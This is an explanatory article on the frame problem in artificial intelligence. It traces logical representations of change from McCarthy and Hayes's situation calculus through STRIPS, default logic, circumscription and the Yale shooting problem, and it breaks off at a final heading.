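# The frame problem in artificial intelligence: change, relevance and the meaning of symbols

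## How early AI represented the world in logic

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence, and later in the philosophy of mind, about how a reasoning system keeps track of a changing world. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969 as a technical problem in logic. Stating what an action changes does not establish what stays the same, and listing everything that stays the same takes far too many further statements. From the late 1970s, philosophers used the name for the broader question of how any thinker finds the knowledge relevant to what it is doing. Discussions of the frame problem also tend to raise the separate question of how the symbols inside a machine come to be about anything. These arguments are hard to understand without knowing the particular plan for building intelligent machines that gave rise to them.

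### Knowledge as sentences

In symbolic AI, as that plan is now known, a program holds its knowledge as explicit, sentence-like structures and reasons by applying formal rules to them. McCarthy (1960) proposed an early version, the "advice taker", in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he had presented at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. The program would draw conclusions from a stock of sentences. These conclusions would be statements or commands, and the program would carry out any command it deduced. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) still wanted a program that "decides what to do by inferring in a formal language".

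McCarthy's example in 1958 was a man at his desk who has to get to the airport. Two of the facts look like this:

`at(I, desk)`
`at(desk, home)`

Here `at` is a predicate, a symbol for a property or relation, with slots for the things that have the property or stand in the relation. Fill the slots and the result is a statement, true or false. An axiom is a statement that the program starts with and does not have to prove. Some axioms are particular facts like the two above, and others are general:

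`at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z) → at(x, z)`, for any x, y and z

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Deduction derives a new statement from existing ones by a rule that never leads from true statements to a false one. If x is `I`, y is `desk` and z is `home`, the program may add `at(I, home)`, a statement nobody had typed in. McCarthy's full argument took more than twenty steps and ended at `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, meaning "walk to the car".

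*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) gives the clearest description of this arrangement, using an imagined robot. The robot stores everything it takes in as sentences in a database, and adds other sentences only when they follow logically from those already there. Whenever the database contains a sentence of the form "I should emit output X now", the robot emits X. McCarthy meant this as a test for theories. He did not want practical machines to run on sentences alone, because acting on stored sentences is slow, and he expected designers to compile some of the same knowledge into faster programs. A ball player similarly has the habit of watching the ball and can also put the advice into words.

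### What the program has access to

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told the audience that the 1958 paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. One of his complaints was that the general axiom about `at` is false. If A is in the immediate neighbourhood of B, and B of C, it does not follow that A is in the neighbourhood of C; otherwise everything would be next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had chosen `at` as a convenient reminder of the relation between a place and a sub-place, for which the axiom holds, and had not been trying to capture the English word.

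McCarthy was probably right about this, but the dispute could make no difference to a program running the axiom. Such a program matches patterns of marks, so it would make the same deductions whether `at` meant "near", "inside" or nothing.

Logicians call the marks of a language, and the rules for building and rearranging them, its syntax. Its semantics is what the marks stand for, and therefore whether the statements made from them are true. In *Semantic Engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) compares syntax to a game like chess, in which only the pieces, positions and legal moves matter. Under some sets of rules, every legal move from true statements yields another true statement. If the starting statements are true under an interpretation, a machine that follows such rules will produce only statements that are true under that interpretation. The designer takes care of the syntax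 and, in Haugeland's phrase, the semantics "will take care of itself". This gave people reason to hope that a machine could reason by rearranging marks.

It also means that the meanings play no part in the machine's operation. Haugeland imagines finding a device that prints strings such as `71÷92×`, which are gibberish when read in the ordinary way but might be in code. Under one code, this string becomes "1 = 83 + 7", a false equation. Under another, it becomes "9 = 27 ÷ 3", and the device's other outputs turn out true as well. The fifteen marks involved can be reassigned in over a trillion ways, almost all of which give nonsense, so Haugeland argues that the code that yields truths is not arbitrary. It captures a real relation between the strings and numbers, and an observer can use it to predict what the device will print next. But the device would print the same strings if nobody ever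 found the code.

Programmers easily forget this because they write their symbols in English. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* describes a corrective suggested by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In a program stating that happiness is a state of mind, the programmer renames `STATE-OF-MIND` as `G1073` and checks whether the program still looks impressive. The renamed program runs exactly as before. What a human reader understands by "happiness" was never available to the program unless an axiom supplied it. The same is true of "key", "safe" and "open", which matter in what follows.

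### Situations, fluents and results

The statement `at(I, desk)` is missing a time. It is true in the morning and false once the man has left for the airport, and a planning program has to consider both times, as well as situations that may never occur. McCarthy and Hayes devised the situation calculus as a notation for this.

McCarthy and Hayes define a situation as "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". Nobody can describe one in full, so the program has only some facts about it. Situations may also be hypothetical. In one of their examples, a Mr Smith has an offer of $250 for his car. He decides to refuse by considering the situation in which he accepts, and he needs only a few facts about that situation to decide.

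A fluent is a property or quantity whose value can differ from one situation to another. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, `raining(x, s)` is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and false otherwise. Other fluents return numbers, such as the height of a falling body.

Actions come in through one more function, `result(p, σ, s)`. Its value is the situation that comes about when person p carries out action σ, starting from situation s. With these pieces McCarthy and Hayes could write down what it takes to open a safe. With whole words in place of their abbreviations, the axiom is:

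`has(person, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) ∧ at(person, safe, s) → open(safe, result(person, opens(safe, key), s))`

The axiom means that if, in situation s, a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key. `opens(safe, key)` names something a person does, while `open` is a fluent, a condition the safe may or may not be in. Without the axiom, the program could not connect the two, because it can't use the resemblance between the words. The expression beginning with `result` takes the place of s because its value is a situation. `fits` has no slot for a situation, which amounts to assuming that a key that fits a safe always will.

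Suppose the database contains the facts that Ann has a key in the present situation, that the key fits the safe, and that she is standing in front of the safe. The program can then prove that the safe would be open if she used the key. For a longer plan, it nests one `result` inside another, so that the situation that results from opening the safe becomes the starting point for taking out the papers. Planning then means finding a chain of actions and a proof that the goal holds in the last situation.

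McCarthy and Hayes knew that `result` was an idealisation, because an action that nobody is going to take may not lead to any definite situation. A man asked how he would feel if he challenged an acquaintance to a duel might reasonably answer that he cannot imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. They called this a blemish but kept using `result`, which seems fair for problems about keys and safes.

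### Knowing enough and finding it in time

A planner of this sort can fail because its axioms do not imply the answer or because it cannot find a proof that exists. McCarthy and Hayes based their approach on this distinction. The epistemological part of AI concerns which facts about the world a machine can have, how to represent them, and which conclusions follow from them. The heuristic part concerns how to search the possible deductions for one that solves the problem. Their 1969 paper deals only with the epistemological part. To keep search out of the discussion, they imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", which never looks for a proof. A person presents the steps of a proof, and the program checks them and acts if they prove that it should.

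McCarthy later turned the distinction into a test involving speed. A theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by deductions from it. It is heuristically inadequate if some program could, but none at a reasonable speed. He thought in 1977 that most of the formalisms then in use failed the epistemological test for general intelligence, so faster computers would not have made them adequate.

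In chess, by contrast, the player lacks no facts, because the rules and the position on the board already determine which moves win. But Haugeland estimates that there are about 31.6 options at each turn, which gives a quadrillion combinations over the next five full moves and 10<sup>120</sup> over a typical game of forty. If a program could consider only three relevant options each time, the five-move search would shrink to 59,049 combinations. Haugeland points out, however, that there is no fail-safe way to tell which three are relevant, since a move that looks terrible occasionally turns out to be brilliant.

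In chess, the candidates are limited to what is on the board. Bar-Hillel's better objection in 1958 was about a machine without that limit, which would have to pick out its premises from countless millions of facts in memory. He doubted that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into those that bear on it and those that do not. McCarthy accepted that real problems would need a more complex model than his airport example, but he held that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them there would make it easy to scale up. Under the 1969 division, Bar-Hillel's question looks like a heuristic one, which logicians could leave until they had got the representation right. Philosophers and AI researchers went on to argue, among other things, about whether it can wait that long.

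### Three problems under one name

The safe axiom illustrates what McCarthy and Hayes called the frame problem. It implies that the safe is open afterwards, but neither it nor any other axiom implies that Ann still has the key. A human reader assumes that she does, but the program can infer only what follows from the axioms. The logical frame problem is how to describe what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate statement, or frame axiom, for each case.

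The relevance problem is how a system finds, in time, the knowledge that bears on what it is doing. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the example of making a midnight snack. The cook knows trillions of things, including that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, and somehow makes the sandwich without going through them all. Dennett knew that "frame problem" had originally meant something narrower. He apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for appropriating the term, and said that he was after what Hayes called "the whole pudding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this wider puzzle the "epistemological" frame problem, which can be confusing because much of it concerns selection and search, and McCarthy would have counted those as heuristic.

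In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own instead of borrowing them from the people who interpret them. In a later commentary, he compared such a system to a book. A sentence in an encyclopedia is about Paris because readers interpret it that way, and the token `safe` in a database seems to get its meaning in the same way.

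People have had reasons for treating these problems as one. Harnad's later commentary, *Problems, Problems* (1993), argues that the frame problem is a symptom of ungrounded symbols. He may be right, but a shared name doesn't show that the two problems are connected, so the claim needs a separate argument. Progress on the problems has also been uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical problem as "more-or-less solved" but treats the wider one as still a threat to the view that the mind works by inference over stored sentences.

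The word "frame" has caused some confusion. According to *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), a set of notes among McCarthy's computer files, it alluded to a frame of reference, like the coordinate systems of physics, to which the independent aspects of the world might be attached. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) used the same word for a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details and default values to fill them. The frame problem is not about these data structures, and McCarthy complained that Minsky had "confused matters".

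## The original problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove that one person, p, could get into conversation with another, q, by telephone. p plans to look up q's number in the phone book and then dial it. At the start, p has a phone book and a telephone, q is at home, and the book lists q. Two further premises describe what the actions do. Anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it, and if q is at home and p has a telephone, dialling q's number puts the two in conversation.

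The premises don't imply that the plan will work. By the time p dials, looking up the number has produced a new situation. The premises that q is at home and that p has a telephone concern only the earlier situation, and the axioms don't rule out that looking up the number changes these facts. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by rewriting the premise about looking up numbers to add that q stays wherever q was and that p still has the telephone. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc". The first is also doubtful, since q may well go out while p is looking up the number.

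A longer plan would need many such additions. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that with n actions and m fluents, a designer might have to write mn of these frame axioms, one for each pair of action and fluent.

### Painting and moving an object

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a smaller example, in which every step is visible. An object A is red and in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Two axioms describe what the actions do:

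1. `Colour(x, c)` holds after `Paint(x, c)`
2. `Position(x, p)` holds after `Move(x, p)`

The starting facts are `Colour(A, Red)` and `Position(A, House)`. After `Paint(A, Blue)`, axiom 1 implies `Colour(A, Blue)`. After `Move(A, Garden)`, axiom 2 implies `Position(A, Garden)`. But the axioms and starting facts don't imply what colour A is after the move. They would all still be true in a world where moving an object always turned it green, and in that world A would end up green. A conclusion follows deductively only if it is true in every world where the premises are true, so we can't deduce that A is still blue.

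Two frame axioms close the gaps:

3. `Colour(x, c)` holds after `Move(x, p)` if `Colour(x, c)` held beforehand
4. `Position(x, p)` holds after `Paint(x, c)` if `Position(x, p)` held beforehand

Axiom 3 rules out the world where moving turns things green, so the program can now prove that A is blue in the garden. Axiom 4 establishes that A is still in the house after the robot paints it, which the program couldn't prove before. The final result doesn't depend on axiom 4, but a plan in which the robot had to fetch A would.

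Axioms 3 and 4 cover only the object that the robot is handling. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, gives four frame axioms for the same two actions, because moving one block also leaves the other blocks where they were, and painting one block leaves the colours of the others unchanged. Two actions and two properties therefore require four frame axioms, one for each pairing. Ten actions and twenty fluents require up to 200. If each of the ten actions changes two fluents, about 20 axioms describe changes, while 180 or more state what stays the same. A hundred actions and a thousand fluents require up to 100,000 frame axioms, and a designer who adds another fluent has to check it against every existing action.

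A designer could tolerate this in a world of blocks, but McCarthy was worried about a general database of common-sense knowledge, for which he thought writing the axioms was infeasible. In an abstract for a 1987 workshop, he also argued that writing them was unnecessary, because people are not conscious of knowing large numbers of frame facts and don't recite them when they tell someone else what an action does.

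### Why one universal law fails

A single law saying that a blue thing stays blue after any action cannot replace all these axioms. If the robot paints a blue object red, the law implies that the object is still blue afterwards, and axiom 1 implies that it is red. Given that nothing is two colours at once, the axioms now contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The law therefore needs a list of exceptions that includes painting, dyeing, bleaching, burning and every other action that can change a colour.

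Even the modest axiom 3 is false as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. A designer can add the condition that the destination is not a pot of paint, but the program must then prove that the garden is not one before it can conclude anything about A, and the next exception someone thinks of will require another condition. The designer wants to say that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion.

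### The proposals of 1969

McCarthy and Hayes sketched two ways forward. The first came from programming. When a program assigns a new value to one variable, the others keep theirs, and the programmer doesn't have to write anything to make them do so. In the same way, a designer could attach a number of fluents to a "frame" and describe each action by the fluents it changes. When person p walks from x to y, the description is:

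`location(p) := tryfor(y, x)`

Here `:=` means "takes the value", and `tryfor(y, x)` equals y if p can get to y, and x if something bars the way.

McCarthy's 1987 draft gives the logic behind this. Let ξ be a state, let `c(var, ξ)` be the contents of a variable in that state, and let `a(var, val, ξ)` be the state that results from giving the variable a new value. The two most important axioms are:

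`c(var, a(var, val, ξ)) = val`
`var1 ≠ var → c(var1, a(var, val, ξ)) = c(var1, ξ)`

The first means that a variable contains whatever value it was last given. The second means that every other variable contains what it did before, so it serves as a frame axiom for all of them. Painting then needs only one axiom, `result(paint(x, c), s) = a(color x, c, s)`, and the number of axioms for actions falls from mn to the number of actions. The program still needs axioms stating that an object's colour and its location are different variables. Stating this for every pair of fluents would take a number of axioms that grows with the square of the number of fluents, but McCarthy remarks that a number proportional to the number of fluents is enough, and leaves the method as an exercise.

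This is a large saving, and the objections to it concern flexibility. McCarthy and Hayes had already noted that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. By 1987 McCarthy also objected that whoever tells the program about a new fluent has to know which frame to attach it to, unless the program has a general way of working that out. Since his first proposal, he had wanted a program that people could tell things to, one fact at a time.

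The second proposal used three new operators, `normally`, `consistent` and `probably`, and a rule for inferring `probably(Φ)` from `normally(Φ)` and `consistent(Φ)`. McCarthy and Hayes introduced it for another difficulty with the telephone. The call may fail because the page is missing from the book, someone has inked out the number, the phone system is out of order, and so on without end. Their axiom states that dialling normally leads to a conversation, without excluding each of these possibilities. The program may then conclude that dialling probably will lead to one, unless the database contains something to the contrary, such as a statement that the phone system is "kaput". They thought that similar rules might replace many frame axioms. For example, a person who has a telephone would normally still have it after looking up a number.

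This was an early form of what became nonmonotonic logic, in which adding a premise can mean that an earlier conclusion no longer follows. No program can determine in every case whether a statement is consistent with all the others, so McCarthy and Hayes suggested settling for whatever a particular proof procedure could show. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

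Hayes then considered general "frame rules" that would carry facts over from one situation to the next. In *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in AI* (1973), he was hopeful because he thought most events change little. If that is right, almost every entry in a full table of actions and fluents will be "no change", and a notation that lists only the exceptions will be short.

### STRIPS and its lists

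The most influential notation of this kind came from the Stanford Research Institute, where Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson were writing a planner for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Their colleague Cordell Green had built a planner on the situation calculus, in which every plan was a proof. In *STRIPS*, the first report on their program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) object that Green's system needed a separate axiom for every relation that an action leaves unchanged. One such axiom stated that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Each time the program evaluated a move, it might have to use this axiom to prove again that some box was still in the same place.

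Nilsson and Fikes took the effects of actions out of the logic altogether. In the published version of the program, Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, give each action a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For pushing object k from m to n, these are:

`push(k, m, n)`
Precondition: `ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m)`
Delete list: `ATR(m)`, `AT(k, m)`
Add list: `ATR(n)`, `AT(k, n)`

`ATR` gives the robot's position and `AT` an object's. The program first tries to prove the precondition from its current database. If it can't, it has to consider a different action. Otherwise, it copies the database, deletes the statements on the delete list and adds those on the add list, leaving everything else unchanged. (In practice, the program used bookkeeping tricks to avoid making the copies.) The program still uses theorem proving, but only within a single database, to determine whether an action is possible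 and whether the goal holds. *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), another of McCarthy's notes, remarks that the preconditions people used were probably simple enough to need little proving.

Suppose the robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c, and the goal is to get both boxes to a. A plan with four steps changes the database like this:

| Action | Deleted | Added | Database afterwards |
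|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | `ATR(a)`, `AT(B, b)`, `AT(C, c)` |
| `goto(a, b)` | `ATR(a)` | `ATR(b)` | `ATR(b)`, `AT(B, b)`, `AT(C, c)` |
| `push(B, b, a)` | `ATR(b)`, `AT(B, b)` | `ATR(a)`, `AT(B, a)` | `ATR(a)`, `AT(B, a)`, `AT(C, c)` |
| `goto(a, c)` | `ATR(a)` | `ATR(c)` | `ATR(c)`, `AT(B, a)`, `AT(C, c)` |
| `push(C, c, a)` | `ATR(c)`, `AT(C, c)` | `ATR(a)`, `AT(C, a)` | `ATR(a)`, `AT(B, a)`, `AT(C, a)` |

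The statement `AT(C, c)` stays unchanged through the first three actions, and the program does no work on it until it needs C. To find such a plan, STRIPS tries to prove the goal. When the proof fails, it looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue.

In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson recalled that frustration with the frame problem had led them to use "ad hoc" representations. The rule that an action affects only what its lists mention had by then become known as the "STRIPS assumption". They called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and noted that many years passed before anyone gave the method a satisfactory formal meaning.

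None of this stopped people from using it. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) still describes STRIPS as a widely adopted framework for classical planning. *STRIPS-WM* (2026), a system that learns descriptions of actions from images, computes the next state with the same rule in one line:

`new = add ∨ (old ∧ ¬del)`

The sign ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A statement is true after an action if the action adds it, or if it was true before and the action doesn't delete it.

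### The spoon in the cup

McDermott named this approach the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the parts of its database that represent something the action has changed, and lets the rest lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the strategy on a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. Written in the manner of STRIPS, the relevant part of its database might be:

`at(cup, cupboard)`
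`at(spoon, cupboard)`
`in(spoon, cup)`

Suppose a robot carries a cup with a spoon in it from the cupboard to the table. The action's delete list contains `at(cup, cupboard)` and its add list contains `at(cup, table)`. Neither list mentions the spoon, so `at(spoon, cupboard)` stays in the database even though it is now false. This doesn't matter if the robot only has to pour tea. If it later has to stir the tea, it will go back to the cupboard for the spoon, which is already on the table.

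The designer could add spoons to the lists, but the cup might instead contain a teabag or a folded receipt. Fikes and Nilsson had the same problem with boxes. Their program might deduce from the positions of two boxes that one was next to the other, and store the result as `NEXTTO(B1, B2)`. When the robot pushed one of them away, the stored statement was out of date, and a designer could not write a delete list in advance that covered everything the program might have deduced. So they divided the predicates into primitive ones, such as `AT`, and derived ones, such as `NEXTTO`. The program kept a record of the primitive statements that each derived statement depended on, and checked that these were still in the database before using the derived statement. The designer could handle the spoon the same way, by making `in(spoon, cup)` and the cup's position primitive and having the program work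 out the spoon's position from them.

The STRIPS rule works as long as the designer can tell which facts are primitive. In *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, McCarthy calls the rule a "rather naive" solution. He grants that separating primitive facts from derived ones is easy for blocks, since which blocks are above others follows from which blocks sit directly on others, but he doubts that common sense in general has any such division. If Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, whether his wife, car or clothes went with him depends on whether he was moving house or taking a trip, and a list of Pat's primitive properties doesn't settle that. Logicians later named the general difficulty of describing an action's indirect effects the ramification problem.

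When Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from the planner's prediction, so Fikes and Nilsson also added a program that monitored the plan as it ran. After each step, it tested only the statements that the rest of the plan depended on. If they were false, it looked for an earlier step from which to resume, and if there was none, it made a new plan. This was a sensible way to handle an unreliable database, though it relied on Shakey's sensors being right. STRIPS also assumed that nothing in the world changes except through the robot's own planned actions. In the telephone example, the same assumption implied that q stayed at home.

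### Writing the statements and computing with them

Frame axioms create work both for the designer who has to write them and for the program that has to use them. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem of specifying what actions do not affect from the inferential one of working out that something has stayed the same in a particular case. McDermott had earlier written of a "computational aspect" of the frame problem, which is how a program could compute an action's consequences without going through all its non-effects.

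A method can reduce the work of writing axioms without shortening the proofs. McCarthy's second assignment axiom is a single line, but if a robot performs a thousand actions and then needs to know whether A is still blue, the straightforward proof applies that line a thousand times, once for each action. Similarly, a short program could print all 200 frame axioms for ten actions and twenty fluents, so the designer wouldn't have to write them by hand, but the proofs would be just as long.

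STRIPS reduces the work for both the designer and the program. The designer lists only what each action changes, and a fact that no action changes remains available after a thousand actions without any proof. McCarthy objected that STRIPS can express only what is true in a single situation. Its database has no names for earlier or later situations, so it cannot record that a box is nearer the door than it was two moves ago, which the situation calculus can express in an ordinary sentence.

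McDermott saw the amount of computation required as a reason to doubt the logical approach as a whole, because most steps in a proof about time would go into showing that things were still true. McCarthy replied that such proofs need not be long if the logic can refer to sets of fluents and to sequences of actions. If all thousand actions consist of moving blocks, and moving blocks affects only where blocks are, one step is enough to prove that no block has changed colour. Anyone can see that solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, does not change the disks' colours, and McCarthy thought that good axioms should allow a short proof of this. He conceded that the proofs could not be shortened in a world where it was completely random which actions affected which fluents, but people could not easily keep track of such a world either.

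He seems to be right about the length of the proofs. But McDermott's complaint could also mean that even short proofs are hard to find, since the program has to identify the right set of fluents before it can take that single step. McCarthy recognised this reading, called it the heuristic problem, and declined to discuss it in the draft.

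## Reasoning by default and the Yale shooting problem

A single rule could replace all the frame axioms: things stay as they are unless something changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common-sense law of inertia. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later argued that whether it is even roughly true depends on which properties one counts. The law is easy to put in English but hard to state in logic because of the word "unless".

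Classical logic cannot express default reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), traces the difficulty to the nature of proof. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Adding premises leaves every step of a proof valid, so new premises can add conclusions but never remove one. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and a logic that lacks it is nonmonotonic.

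### The bridge and the leaking boat

McCarthy's favourite illustration was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank.

The computer scientist Saul Amarel had represented each state of the puzzle with three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and has to reach 000. A missionary and a cannibal row over, which gives 220, the missionary rows back, which gives 321, and nine more crossings lead to 000. McCarthy was interested in what justifies replacing the English text with those digits in the first place.

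He imagines giving the puzzle to a dunce, who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If the puzzler rules out bridges, the dunce suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. He is logically right every time, because the premises are compatible with all these possibilities.

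This is the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. It differs from the logical frame problem, which concerns what a successful action leaves unchanged. The puzzle also contains the frame problem, since its text doesn't state that rowing leaves the number of missionaries the same.

McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a premise that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people solve the puzzle without one. He suggested treating "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that may or may not exist. By common sense, a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from its information. If the text later mentions a leak, the conjecture no longer rules the leak out and the plan has to be dropped, although nothing in the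 original text has turned out false.

Some of McCarthy's critics wanted to use probabilities instead, since bridges and sea monsters are merely unlikely. He replied that people arrive at the normal reading before any of these possibilities occurs to them, so they have nothing to assign probabilities to. His reply seems right for the puzzle. He granted that on a real riverbank the normal reading is only a hypothesis, and a sensible traveller might look for a bridge.

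### Reiter's frame default

The first nonmonotonic rule for the frame problem came from the Swedish computer scientist Erik Sandewall. In 1967 he had given a programming system an operator called `unless`, for rules with too many exceptions to list. (His example of an exception was that the ceiling is falling down.) Sandewall (2008), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, recalls how he applied it to the frame problem at a workshop in 1971. With McCarthy and Hayes's `result` for the next situation, his rule is:

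`IS(o, p, s), Unless ENDS(o, p, result(a, s)) => IS(o, p, result(a, s))`

If object o has property p in situation s, and the program cannot prove that o loses p when action a occurs, the rule allows it to conclude that o still has p afterwards. Further rules determine which properties an object loses, and losing one can lead to losing another. For instance, someone who stops being alive also stops being a friend of y.

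Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), credited Sandewall with the idea but left out `ENDS`. In his 1980 paper "A Logic for Default Reasoning", the logician Raymond Reiter gave the rule the form now known as the frame default:

```
R(x, s) : M R(x, s′)
--------------------
      R(x, s′)
```

Here `s′` is the situation that results from an action in `s`, and `M` means "it is consistent to assume". If x has property R before the action, and it is consistent to assume that x will still have R afterwards, the default lets us conclude that it will. The default applies when the robot moves a blue block, because nothing implies that the block stops being blue. It does not apply when the robot paints the block red, because the axioms then imply that the block is not blue. If the rule were a universal law in classical logic, painting the block would produce a contradiction.

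"Consistent" has to mean consistent with everything the program ends up believing, including what it believes by default, which makes the rule circular. Reiter avoided this circularity by testing finished sets of beliefs. For a candidate set E, he discarded every default whose assumption conflicts with E and treated the remaining defaults as ordinary rules of inference. If the set of everything that follows from the axioms and these rules is exactly E, then E is an extension, a coherent set of beliefs that the theory permits.

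A theory can have more than one extension. Sandewall had pointed this out in 1971 with a small example, in which A is true and there are two rules:

`A, Unless B => C`
`A, Unless C => B`

One extension contains C and the other contains B. A cautious reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, which here means A, the statement "B or C", and whatever follows from these two.

### Circumscription

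McCarthy's own method leaves the rules of inference alone and adds a formula to the axioms. Let `A(P)` be the axioms, which contain a predicate P, and let `A(Φ)` be the same axioms with another predicate Φ put in P's place. The circumscription of P is:

`A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))`

The sign ∀x means "for every x". Suppose that Φ satisfies all the axioms about P, and that everything with Φ also has P. The formula then implies that only things with Φ have P. So P is true only of things that must have it.

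In one of McCarthy's examples, the axioms state that A, B and C are blocks. Let `Φ(x)` mean that x is A, B or C. Both conditions on the left are true, so it follows that A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone adds that D is a block, this Φ no longer satisfies the axioms, and the program can no longer draw that conclusion. If the axioms instead state only that A is a block or B is a block, circumscription implies only that either A is the sole block or B is.

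We can also put the same idea in terms of models. A model is a way things could be that makes all the axioms true. It is minimal in P if no other model makes P true of only some of the same things while agreeing about everything else. Whatever follows by circumscription is true in every minimal model.

McCarthy applied circumscription to change by introducing a predicate `AB`, for "abnormal". A single axiom states that a fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event, and circumscription then makes as few things abnormal as possible. He hoped this would solve the frame problem for blocks that a robot can move and paint.

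### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the method on a story with three events. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man, whom later accounts call Fred. The axioms are:

1. `T(ALIVE, S0)`
2. `T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s))`, for any s
3. `T(LOADED, s) → AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) ∧ T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s))`, for any s
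4. `T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))`, for any f, e and s

`T(f, s)` means that fact f is true in situation s. Fred is alive at the start (axiom 1), and loading a gun makes it loaded (axiom 2). Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him and is abnormal with respect to his being alive (axiom 3). Axiom 4 is the law of inertia. The situations are S0 at the start, S1 after loading, S2 after waiting and S3 after shooting.

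Without circumscription, the axioms imply that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, and they settle nothing about the later situations. So the program has to assume that things are normal wherever it can. Start at the beginning and work forwards:

- Nothing implies that loading is abnormal for Fred's being alive. Assume that it is normal, and by axiom 4 he is alive in S1.
- Assume likewise that waiting is normal for both facts. In S2 Fred is alive and the gun is loaded.
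- By axiom 3, the shot is abnormal for his being alive, and he is dead in S3.

That is the story everyone expects, and it contains one abnormality. Now start at the end and work backwards:

- Assume that the shot is normal for Fred's being alive.
- By axiom 3, the gun cannot be loaded in S2, because shooting with a loaded gun would have been abnormal.
- But the gun is loaded in S1, by axiom 2. By axiom 4, waiting must have been abnormal for its being loaded.
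- Nothing else has to be abnormal, so Fred is alive in all four situations.

| Situation | Fred dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after `LOAD` | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after `WAIT` | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after `SHOOT` | dead | alive |
| Abnormal | `ALIVE` during `SHOOT` | `LOADED` during `WAIT` |

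Every model of this story contains at least one abnormality. If nothing were abnormal, the gun would stay loaded through the wait, and axiom 3 would then make the shot abnormal. Circumscription prefers one model to another if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. The two models in the table have exactly one abnormality each, Fred's in one and the gun's in the other, so neither is preferred to the other. Both are minimal, because only a model with no abnormalities could be preferred to either. Counting abnormalities would not favor either model, since each has one.

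Circumscription therefore yields only the conclusions that are true in both models. Fred is alive in S1 and S2, but he could be alive or dead in S3.

A loaded gun doesn't unload itself while someone waits, but the axioms don't include this fact. Adding it would mean writing a frame axiom for waiting and loaded guns, and circumscription was supposed to make such axioms unnecessary.

Logicians already knew that defaults could conflict. In the standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The two rules plainly conflict, and it seems right to draw no conclusion. The shooting story surprised Hanks and McDermott because it has only one default rule, and two uses of that rule conflict. Assuming that the wait was normal makes the shot abnormal, and vice versa. They got the same two outcomes when they replaced circumscription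 with default logic or with a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, and again when they replaced the situation calculus with another notation for time.

### McDermott's conclusion and McCarthy's answer

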